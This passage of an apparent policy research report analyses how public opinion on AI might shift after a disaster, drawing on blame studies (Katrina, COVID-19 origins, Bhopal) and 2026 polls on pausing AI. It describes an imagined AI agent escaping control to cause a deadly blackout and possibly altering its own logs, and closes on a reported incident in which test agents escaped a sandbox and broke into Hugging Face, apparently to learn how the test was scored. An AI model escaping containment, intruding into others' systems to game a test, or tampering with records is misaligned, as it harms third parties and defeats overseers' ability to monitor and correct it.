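| Concentrated interests | Strong: employers and AI companies | Strong: AI companies, chipmakers and investors |
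| Habit | Moderate | Almost none |
| Rivalry with other states | Moderate | Strong |

Ordinary users would lose little in the short run from a halt to the development of new AI models, because they don't depend on models that haven't been built yet. Swiss voters made a similar distinction when they approved a ban on new nuclear reactors but rejected a faster shutdown of existing ones. Resistance to a halt would come mainly from companies, investors and national security officials, who are few but well organised. People hoping for better medicines from future models might join them.

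A halt would also be harder to define than a moratorium on reactors. Companies can make an existing model more capable by giving it extra training, better tools or more computing time for each task. They need to update models to fix security flaws, so a law would have to distinguish repairs from improvements. The same chips can both train and run models, so cheating is hard to detect from outside.

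Halting training also wouldn't remove the danger that had just killed people, because the agent in the imagined blackout ran on a model that already existed. To deal with that danger, the government would have to either make the company withdraw the model or ban similar agents from acting without supervision, and businesses that relied on such agents would object.

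## Experiments and polls on disputed blame

Forcing a company to withdraw a dangerous agent requires people to agree that the agent did the damage. After the imagined blackout, people could offer at least five different explanations of the cause, and several could be true at once.

| Account | Evidence that could support it | Who would hold the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted on its own | Logs of its instructions and actions | The AI company |
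| The company was careless | Test results and warnings from staff | The AI company |
| A user told the agent to attack | Account records and conversations | The AI company |
| A foreign state did it | Traces in networks, intercepted messages | Intelligence agencies |
| The grid failed by itself | Equipment records and weather data | Electricity companies |

A log automatically records the instructions a model receives and the actions it takes. The company can read it before anyone else, and an agent capable of disabling a power grid might have altered it. Even an honest company would have reason to withhold some of it, because the details could help someone repeat the attack. The much smaller Hugging Face breach of July 2026 produced competing accounts of what happened.

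One prediction is that such doubt weakens a backlash, because people who blame different culprits can't unite behind one demand. A rival prediction is that each side settles on its own culprit and becomes more hostile. In a made-up example, 60% of the people who blame the AI company support a halt to AI development, as do 40% of everyone else. If the cause is clear and 90% blame the company, total support is 58%. If the cause is disputed and only 50% blame the company, total support is 50%, so doubt has removed 8 of the 18 points that the disaster would have added. For greater hostility to make up for that loss, support among those who blame the company would have to rise from 60% to 76%. Anger about a suspected cover-up might cause a rise that large.

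### Party labels and job titles after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans in August 2005 and killed well over a thousand people. City, state and federal officials from both parties shared responsibility for the poor response. In May 2006 the political scientists Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo asked 397 American adults to rank seven of these officials by how much they deserved blame for the deaths and damage. According to START (2006), a research consortium on terrorism, the researchers showed some people the officials' parties, some their job titles and some both.

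People blamed officials of the opposing party more when they saw party labels. Simmons (2019) later drew on this finding in *Crisis and Confidence* to study blame for police shootings. When people saw job titles, which showed what each official had been in charge of, their rankings followed those duties more closely. Malhotra (2008) reports in *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System* that Democrats and Republicans even changed their rankings in the same direction after seeing the titles.

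The experiment shows that a few words can change whom people blame, but the ranking doesn't measure how angry they are, because respondents had to put someone first even if they thought all seven officials did their best. Only about a hundred people saw each version of the list. Healy, Kuo and Malhotra (2014), who ran a related experiment on the September 11 attacks, argue that party labels are likely to mislead people more when they judge a government's handling of a crisis than when they judge its policies.

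It isn't obvious which political side would blame the AI. An AI model has no party, but its maker may have well-known political friends. Castelo and Ward (2021) surveyed 400 people online for *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* and found that socially conservative people were less comfortable with AI in driverless cars and medical diagnosis. Yet by 2026 Republicans in Congress were much friendlier to data centres than Democrats. Conservatism also explained at most about 4% of the differences in comfort, so politicians' first statements after a disaster could easily matter more.

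### When a machine is among the suspects

Most experiments on blaming machines concern harms much smaller than a disaster. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants about crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car. Participants put more blame on whichever one made a mistake, but when both did, they blamed the machine less.

Records of what an AI did can change how jurors judge a human. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain bleed case, 50% sided with the patient when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% did when the AI had spotted it. The same reasoning could hurt an AI company. If its logs showed that a manager had ignored an alert from monitoring software about the agent's behaviour, an accident that had seemed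 mysterious would look like ordinary negligence.

The excuse that the AI acted on its own sometimes works. In eight studies, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that people felt less outrage when a hiring algorithm discriminated against women than when a human did, and were less likely to hold the company responsible. They also saw the algorithm as less prejudiced. But people judge discrimination partly by motive, and having meant no harm would probably help a company less if its product had killed 4,000 people.

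*Framing the Origins of Covid-19* (Bolsen and Palm, 2020) reviews research in which blaming an identifiable person or group made people angrier and more eager to punish, particularly if they assumed that the culprit had free will. It also cites Debra Javeline's study of Russians whose employers had stopped paying them in the 1990s. Those who blamed somebody specific were more likely to protest than those who spread the blame widely, even when spreading it was more accurate. An AI agent is a specific culprit but can't be imprisoned, so much of the anger would probably shift to identifiable executives.

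### What Americans believe about the origin of COVID-19

COVID-19 offers the best record of how opinion develops when the cause of a disaster stays in dispute. According to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), most virologists who study the question think the virus passed to people from animals, and the World Health Organization said in June 2025 that the available evidence pointed that way. But the Chinese government supplied incomplete data, and nobody has found an infected animal from the Wuhan market where many early cases appeared. Some American intelligence agencies favour an accidental laboratory leak, with low to moderate confidence.

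The public started closer to the virologists than it ended up. In March 2020, 43% of Americans thought the virus had come about naturally and 29% thought somebody had made it in a laboratory, according to Pew Research Center (2020). The Economist and YouGov have since asked several times whether the virus came from a laboratory in China. The table uses figures from YouGov (2021), YouGov (2023) and Mahoning Matters' *Do you trust what government says on COVID origins?*

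| "Definitely" or "probably" from a Chinese laboratory | All | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 49% | 33% | 72% | 39 points |
| May–June 2021 | 58% | 43% | 77% | 34 points |
| March 2023 | 66% | 53% | 85% | 32 points |
| May 2025 | 57% | 40% | 81% | 41 points |

YouGov's 2023 article gives 54% for May 2020, so the first rise may have been smaller than it looks. The parties disagreed from the start and moved in the same direction for three years. The gap between them was about as wide in 2025 as in 2020, so years of doubt did not steadily widen it.

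The size of the partisan gap depends heavily on the question. In early June 2021, Morning Consult found that 70% of Republicans and 32% of Democrats believed in a laboratory leak, as Hot Air's *Poll* (2021) reports. According to The Week's *Poll*, a Politico-Harvard survey later that month put the figures at 59% and 52%, a gap of 7 points rather than 38.

Officials whom Democrats trusted seem to have influenced their views. President Biden had ordered an intelligence inquiry into COVID-19's origin in May 2021, and Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on the disease, had said the idea was worth investigating. Robert Blendon, who designed the Politico-Harvard survey, thought both had made Democrats more receptive to it, according to Townhall (2021).

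A cleaner test came in February 2023, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Biden's own Energy Department now considered a laboratory leak likely. Morning Consult had surveyed about 2,200 adults just before the report and repeated the survey a week later. Belief in a leak had hardly changed since June 2021, according to Morning Consult's *As Debate Over COVID-19 Origins Heats Up Again*, but it rose from 44% to 51% within that week, according to its *Record-High Share of Americans Believe the Coronavirus Leaked From Chinese Lab* (2023). Belief rose by 10 points among Democrats, 5 among Republicans and 4 among independents, even though only about half the public had heard much about the report and the department had low confidence in its conclusion. YouGov found no similar jump, perhaps because its question let people call the leak "probably true" without comparing it with a natural origin.

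In April 2025 the Trump administration launched a website saying that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory. A month later 40% of Democrats agreed, down 13 points from 2023. The drop is what we would expect if people discount a finding that suits a president they oppose, but the polls were two years apart, so the website may not have caused it. Most Republicans also had little or no trust in what the government said about the virus's origin, even though their own president now agreed with them.

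### From blaming a laboratory to restricting research

Two experiments from spring 2020 suggest that blaming a laboratory has only a small effect on whether people want tighter limits on risky virus research.

Bolsen and Palm randomly assigned 1,071 people to read a short article saying that the virus came from animals, one saying that it came from a Chinese laboratory, one presenting both accounts, or nothing. The laboratory article raised belief in a laboratory origin by 0.40 on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of that belief went with 0.63 points more support for making China pay or letting others sue it, but only 0.22 points less support for funding research on animal coronaviruses. Multiplying the steps gives the article's estimated effect through this belief:

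- on penalising China: 0.40 × 0.63 = 0.25 points
- on funding research: 0.40 × −0.22 = −0.09 points

The second step is only a correlation, because Bolsen and Palm could control which article people read but not what they believed. Their question was also about extra money for research, which is quite different from a ban.

In *Narratives and opinion polarization*, Antinyan, Bassetti and colleagues (2024) gave 3,086 Americans either extracts from real news coverage or no story. The laboratory story raised the probability people gave to an accident from 21% to 33%. It did not change how much they agreed, on average, that scientific progress should rapidly continue despite ethical and safety concerns, which is close to the question people would face about AI.

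Although the averages did not show it, people in Republican-leaning states became less supportive of foreign trade and of action on climate change after reading the laboratory story, compared with people in Democratic-leaning states. The gap on climate grew by 0.33 on a five-point scale, even though the story did not mention climate. The participants were younger and more liberal than the country as a whole, and the gap on science grew too little to distinguish from chance. Still, a story about the cause of a disaster can apparently remind people which political side they are on, and an AI disaster might do the same.

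The polls are evidence against the simple version of the first prediction. By March 2023, two thirds of Americans in the YouGov survey, including most Democrats, believed the virus came from a laboratory, so disagreement about the cause can't by itself explain why no popular movement formed against the research. President Trump didn't order a pause in federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes viruses spread more easily or do more harm, until May 2025. A year later, only 15% of likely voters said they were very familiar with such research, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026).

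Much of the anger over COVID-19 fell on China and on particular Americans. America's New Majority Project's *Two-Thirds of Americans Believe COVID-19 Originated in a Chinese Laboratory* reports that in 2023, 46% of respondents thought somebody had probably or definitely released the virus on purpose, and 34% thought not. People who believe the release was deliberate have an enemy to blame, and better laboratory safety rules would do little to address their complaint.

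Fauci, whose institute had helped to fund research in Wuhan, still faced criticism in 2026. Confidence in him fell between April and August, after he refused to answer a Senate committee's questions, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who accuses him of covering up a lab leak, asked the Justice Department to prosecute him. In an August poll reported by Armchair Mayor (2026), 43% called the criticism of Fauci fair and 36% called it unfair. Among Trump's most committed Republican supporters, 89% called it fair. Some COVID-19 scientists also received threats.

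This looks more like the second prediction, except that the suspicion has lasted without growing. In May 2026, Rasmussen Reports found that 63% of likely voters thought American officials had probably helped to cover up China's role, compared with 66% three years earlier. In the 2026 poll, 78% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats thought so. Fear of nuclear power usually faded faster after an accident than this suspicion has.

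Both parties did want an investigation into COVID-19's origin. Almost two thirds of each party called it extremely or very important in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Democrats believe COVID-19 originated in Wuhan lab*, and in 2023 the Senate voted unanimously to declassify intelligence on the origin. After a disputed AI disaster, a law forcing companies to hand over their logs might therefore pass much more easily than a ban.

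### Union Carbide's sabotage claim

Everybody agreed that the 1984 Bhopal disaster began when water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate and set off the reaction that released the gas, but they disputed how the water got there. Plant workers and Indian investigators mostly thought it had leaked in while staff were washing out nearby pipes. Union Carbide said in 1986 that a disgruntled worker had deliberately connected a hose to the tank. Engineering consultants the company hired supported this account in 1988, arguing that water from the pipes could not have reached the tank.

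Here the government controlled much of the evidence, because Indian police took charge of the plant and its records. Union Carbide complained that it had to wait more than a year to interview key workers. An AI disaster would be roughly the reverse, since the company would start with the logs. But people were also suspicious of Union Carbide, because it had an obvious financial interest in blaming somebody else.

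Even if the sabotage theory was true, it could not fully clear the company. Sabotage would explain how the reaction started, but not why so much gas reached the city. The tank's refrigeration was off, and the equipment meant to neutralise or burn escaping gas was out of service or too weak to handle the leak.

Union Carbide paid $470 million in a settlement in 1989, before any civil trial could decide between the accounts. An Indian court convicted seven former executives of the company's Indian subsidiary of negligence in 2010, but nobody was ever prosecuted for sabotage. For decades, survivors continued to burn effigies of Warren Anderson, the company's chairman at the time of the leak. Without polls we can't tell whether the sabotage claim softened opinion elsewhere, but it did not end the hostility of the people most affected.

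### Which way doubt would push

Doubt about whether AI was involved would help AI companies much more than doubt about which human was at fault. Only two of the accounts of the blackout could fully clear the developer: the grid failed by itself, or a foreign state attacked it with its own tools. If a user or a foreign state hijacked the agent, the company would still have built an agent that they could hijack, and people would argue about blame much as they did after Bhopal.

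A foreign culprit would be the most useful to the industry, because the blackout would then look more like a foreign challenge, as Sputnik did, than an industry failure like Three Mile Island. In Bolsen and Palm's experiment, blaming a Chinese laboratory was tied far more closely to support for punishing China than to support for cutting research. The company would therefore find its initial story about foreign hackers convenient and tempting, and officials might want to believe it too.

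An official finding should reduce the division if it comes before politicians take sides, especially if it embarrasses the people announcing it. A president close to the AI industry who blamed an AI company could probably persuade voters in both parties, while the industry's opponents might persuade only their own side. This deserves only moderate confidence because the evidence is mainly the shift among Democrats in 2023. But an early finding that turns out to be wrong would give people good reason to distrust the next one, as happened with British beef.

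An independent investigation would help most if it controlled the evidence from the first day, as American air accident investigators control the wreckage of a crashed plane. Congress is a poor substitute, since only 35% of Americans in 2023 were even somewhat confident that its COVID-19 inquiry would reach the right answer, although most approved of the inquiry. The Katrina experiment suggests that a report should also spell out who had which job, including who approved the test, who received the alerts and who could have switched the agent off.

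In the imagined case, the investigators report after six weeks, long after the company began blaming hackers. Many people would still change their minds about the cause, as they did about COVID-19. Continued disagreement among experts would give politicians a reason to oppose a general halt, so support for one would probably be lower than after an undisputed disaster. But people who accepted the finding would see the false story as a cover-up, and their anger at the company's leaders could last for years.

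## What polls on AI show before any disaster

A disaster would add to existing anger at AI companies. By September 2026, most Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly, and about three quarters had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Polls from that year can serve as a baseline for measuring any later shift, but their results depend heavily on which answers pollsters offered.

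### Slowing down, stopping and regulating

In a national poll released on 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked what AI companies in the United States should do about the pace of development. Given four options, 47% of respondents wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. Two weeks earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had similarly reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

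Support for a halt looks much larger when people can only accept or reject it. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% of 1,509 adults favoured pausing work on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place, and 16% opposed it. Respondents were first told that some experts had proposed the idea, which may have made it sound more respectable. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two thirds of respondents favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. Nearly three quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many evidently supported both.

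In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator set safety rules. More than two thirds agreed with it, according to Common Dreams.

The best evidence on wording comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and asked them to choose between pairs of policies. One policy would ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Another would set mandatory standards requiring companies to prevent their most advanced models from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. A third would leave AI unregulated and hold users responsible for anything illegal they did with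 it. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

| What pollsters asked Americans | When | Support for a halt or ban |
|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence? (Common Dreams) | September 2026 | Over two thirds |
| Do you support or oppose a temporary pause? (Verasight) | July–August 2025 | 67% |
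| Would you choose a temporary ban or no regulation? (AI Policy Institute) | June 2026 | 63% |
| Which of four options on pace is closest to your view? (Quinnipiac University) | September 2026 | 30% |
| Would you choose a temporary ban or mandatory standards? (AI Policy Institute) | June 2026 | 21% |

These answers are less contradictory than they look, because most people seem to like strict rules best, a temporary halt second and no regulation least. They therefore back a halt when the alternative is no regulation. After the imagined blackout, support for a ban would depend partly on whether Congress had also proposed rules that people expected to work. If the agent had escaped while its developer was following mandatory standards, new rules would look like a much weaker alternative to a ban.

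The same survey, by the AI Policy Institute, shows how easily people agree with a cautious statement when they don't have to give anything up for it. 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, but only 21% chose a ban on AI more powerful than today's over standards. The two policies aren't identical, because a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans, but that difference is unlikely to account for the 61-point gap.

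Offering a middle option also changes the results. Quinnipiac University found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, while 39% said more harm and 9% more good. Gallup asked about society in general rather than daily life, so the middle option may not explain the whole difference. But Gallup's result suggests that many people have mixed feelings about AI, and the people who changed sides after the nuclear accidents were mostly those without settled views.

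Wording seems to matter less when polls ask whether AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a February survey that let people answer "not sure". In that survey, 63% said too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right, and 16% were unsure. Perhaps people who are unsure tend to say the pace is about right when they can't answer "not sure", though the polls were also seven months apart.

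AI looks more popular when pollsters ask about its use in science and technology than when they ask about its effect on the country. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% agreed it would make life worse. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults in February and March about AI's effect on the country over the next decade, 42% expected it to be negative and 17% positive.

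### Distrust and anger

Polls suggest that Americans trust AI itself more than the people who run AI companies. In the September poll by Quinnipiac University, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. In a Rutgers survey, 46% were confident that AI would act in the public interest. The samples and wording differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits the expectation that the public would direct its anger at executives after a disaster.

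Such low trust would also make it harder for a company to blame foreign hackers, as the developer does in the imagined blackout. The government might not be believed more readily. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, compared with 59% who doubted that companies would develop it responsibly.

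The share of Americans who told Rutgers they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026. That rise of 0.60 in log-odds is almost the same as the rise in opposition to local nuclear plants between 1976 and 1979, but it happened without a disaster. Rutgers recruited both samples from online panels and weighted them to resemble the population, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. Still, if the blackout happened next January, researchers who used the summer of 2026 as their baseline could mistake months of earlier growth in anger for an effect of the disaster, as happened with Gallup's old baseline for Three Mile Island.

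Anger was still less common than milder feelings. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026 and let them choose as many descriptions of their feelings about advances in AI as they liked. Of these, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in late June how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned had been 50% a year earlier, while Rutgers's measure of anger rose a lot over a somewhat longer period, so people can become angrier even when the level of concern barely changes.

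Most people worry more about humans misusing AI than about an escaped agent. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In the first days after the blackout, many Americans might therefore assume that a human was behind it.

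Polls differ on which age groups are most hostile to AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of likely voters aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those under 35. In the Gallup survey, young adults were unusually negative, with 47% of those under 30 saying that AI does more harm than good. Different questions and samples could explain the discrepancy, and likely voters under 35 may not resemble other young people. Any one of these polls is a poor basis for predicting which generation would lead a protest.

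### Which party people trust on AI

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the midterms. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of it. Neither party had what political scientists call issue ownership of AI, so a disaster would not automatically send voters to either one. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, quoted in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, thinks either party could gain if it persuaded the public that it had the right approach.

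Democrats were more worried than Republicans about the pace of AI, but the size of the gap varied between polls. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. In an earlier YouGov poll, which ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said much the same. The parties may have moved apart over the summer, perhaps because Trump had argued against a slowdown, saying it would help China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Differences between the two pollsters could also explain the wider gap.

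Which party trusts AI more has already changed once. In a Rutgers survey in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, the figures were 44% and 56%. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, which may explain the change and would suggest that partisans take cues about AI from whoever is in power. The parties were much closer on policy, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting strict regulation.

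Labow reports that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. The parties disagreed more about reducing environmental harm and competing with other countries. After a disaster, politicians could therefore start from agreement if they focused on control of AI agents, but a debate about whether new rules would let China get ahead would quickly divide people by party.

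### Other countries

American opinion is a poor guide to the rest of the world. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Americans were among the more pessimistic. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans said AI's current effect on society was negative, 10% said it was positive, and most said it was mixed.

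Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied what people in seven countries want from AI regulation. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people pairs of invented proposals and asked which they preferred. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because they varied these features at random, they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

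People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first rather than innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other features. If the two goals appeared equally often, people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This preference is clear but much weaker than the American majorities of 80% or more for keeping AI under control would suggest.

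The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Chinese respondents were still among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general, but they preferred national rules to international ones. Americans had no clear preference between the two. After an American disaster, Europeans might call for a worldwide halt much more than people in the United States and China, the two countries that lead AI development.

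### Does perceived risk lead to support for bans?

People who see more risk in AI are much more likely to want it banned. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) draws this finding from a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with four statements about risk, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm future generations. They used the same scale to rate their support for bans on developing AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train such AI, and on creating sentient AI.

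Average support for the bans was 4.71, slightly above the neutral point of 4, and support correlated with perceived risk at 0.64. Bullock and colleagues then controlled for age, income, politics, exposure to AI, and trust in governments, companies and AI itself. Support was still 0.59 standard deviations higher among people whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher. The two measures have almost the same standard deviation, so each extra point of perceived risk went with about 0.59 points more support.

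It is tempting to use this number as a forecast. If the blackout raised average perceived risk by one point, support for bans would rise from 4.7 to 5.3. But the survey compared different people at one time, and there are several reasons why the same people might not change in this way:

- A general dislike of technology could make somebody both see AI as risky and want to ban it, even if neither opinion causes the other.
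- People who want a ban for another reason, such as protecting their jobs, may rate the risks highly to justify it.
- Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, which would inflate the correlation. Bullock and colleagues checked for this kind of problem and found no strong sign of it, but say that their test can't rule it out.
- A disaster would also change other opinions. People who trusted the government more were slightly more supportive of bans, so an accident that embarrassed regulators could increase fear while weakening confidence in a ban.

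In Japan after Fukushima, anxiety rose far more than opposition to new reactors did. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky more strongly preferred safety over innovation, but their experiment can't show whether seeing AI as risky caused that preference, because they randomly varied the proposals, not how risky people thought AI was. To measure how a disaster affects support for a ban, researchers would need to survey people before and after a real one, or at least show a convincing account of an invented one to a random half of the people they survey.

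### Using the baseline after a disaster

Many of these figures are already too high to rise much. The table shows how three American results from September 2026 would change if opinion shifted as much, in log-odds, as it did in two cases from the nuclear polls. The smaller shift is the American one against local nuclear plants between 1976 and 1979, and the larger is the British one after Chernobyl.

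| Answer | September 2026 | After a shift of 0.61 | After a shift of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% | 44% | 53% |
| AI is developing too fast | 64% | 77% | 83% |
| AI companies must meet independent safety standards | 86% | 92% | 94% |

The same change in attitudes raises support for stopping by as much as 23 points, but support for standards by no more than 8. A newspaper that reported only the last row might conclude that the public had hardly reacted. The share of people who give the strongest answers has much more room to rise. Before any disaster, 38% were very concerned about human survival and 45% had no trust at all in AI company leaders.

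Support for a policy is also easy to give when a pollster doesn't mention its drawbacks. The 86% in the Quinnipiac University poll supported standards "even if it slows down AI development", but most of them would have seen a slowdown as closer to a benefit, since 77% of the same public wanted AI development to slow down or stop. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach over rapid progress that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. That pollster at least gave people a reason to want speed, but didn't tell them that caution would mean falling behind.

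Support for a ban would probably be lower if pollsters asked people whether they would accept one that made their employer's software worse or reduced their retirement savings, but these polls don't show by how much. Whether people act on their views is an even stricter test of support. In the 2024 experiment by Battiston and colleagues, far more people said they would sign a petition about AI than did.

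Large majorities can also support action on an issue but give it little weight compared with other issues. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) found that 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent. But that question was about AI alone, so it doesn't show how AI ranked against other issues. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this doesn't show how they themselves will vote.

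The importance voters give to AI when choosing a candidate could matter more than the size of the majority worried about it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 64% of voters think AI is moving too fast and one in twenty of them would choose a candidate mainly on that issue. They would make up about 3% of the electorate. If a disaster raised the proportion to one in four, they would make up 16%, enough to decide most competitive elections if they voted the same way, even if the 64% had not changed. To detect that shift, pollsters would have to ask people, before and after the disaster, to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list.

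## How the public responded to AI warnings and incidents

Polls taken before a disaster can't show how people react when the news about AI gets worse. Researchers have studied this on a small scale by showing people alarming headlines, and in July 2026 a real incident provided evidence of how a whole country reacts.

### Experiments with warnings

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI threatening humanity's survival. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the items from real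 headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ only in content.

The extinction stories made people slightly more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, their ratings rose by 0.28 points in the February experiment and 0.25 in the June one, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, also used in June, the rise was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and Hoes and Gilardi could not distinguish it from chance after correcting for the number of tests. The stories did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants thought more likely than a catastrophe whatever they had read.

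Five short items are less alarming than weeks of news coverage, so real warnings might have more effect. But the participants had agreed to read the items, and many would have scrolled past them at home.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction warnings do not get people to act. They want public pressure for AI regulation themselves, so they have no obvious motive to belittle such warnings. They give three psychological reasons:

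- People avoid thinking about death, and cling to their existing views when something reminds them of it.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so they find forecasts of rapidly improving AI unrealistic.
- People engage most with dangers they can connect to their own lives, which is difficult when the danger has no precedent.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while warnings about extinction had the least in every demographic group. Internet searches for "AI extinction" also stayed very low after prominent warnings in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. The search figures are weak evidence, because people can worry about extinction without searching for it.

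These reasons would apply differently after a disaster. Anybody whose heating had failed in the imagined blackout could connect an escaped agent to their own life. Similarly, Trippenbach and colleagues think *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected opinion partly because millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. But 4,000 deaths would also remind people of their own mortality. If that makes them cling to their existing views, a disaster could harden some opinions about AI instead of changing them.

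Even people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction may not treat it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue, only about 2% thought it was likely and did name AI. That is roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these estimates imprecise, but the two groups gave AI similar priority.

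### A real incident in focus groups

Real events may persuade people who are unmoved by warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a message.

The late July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced them with the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. Engagious reports that the change had a sizable persuasive effect, because participants now saw the risk as real, whereas the July groups had seen it as conjecture. Conservatives grudgingly accepted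 government regulation, though they preferred specific rules, such as a compulsory off switch, to "more regulation" in general.

This is weak evidence. Engagious was looking for an effective case for AI safety rules, and participants found some of the arguments in the opposing script it tested feeble. Engagious does not report the number of participants or their dial scores, and focus groups are usually small and do not represent the public. The August script also differed in other ways, including an open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed some sceptics.

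The incident may not have changed participants' policy views much either. In July, they had already supported all six proposed rules, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The incident seems to have had more effect on how plausible they found the danger.

### Rogue agents or careless containment

On 20 July 2026, *This one was different from anything we had handled before* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the model-sharing site Hugging Face had confirmed an attack by an AI agent. OpenAI then announced that the attackers were its own agents. The company had been testing their hacking ability in an environment that should have had no internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find information about how the test was scored. The attack caused no known deaths.

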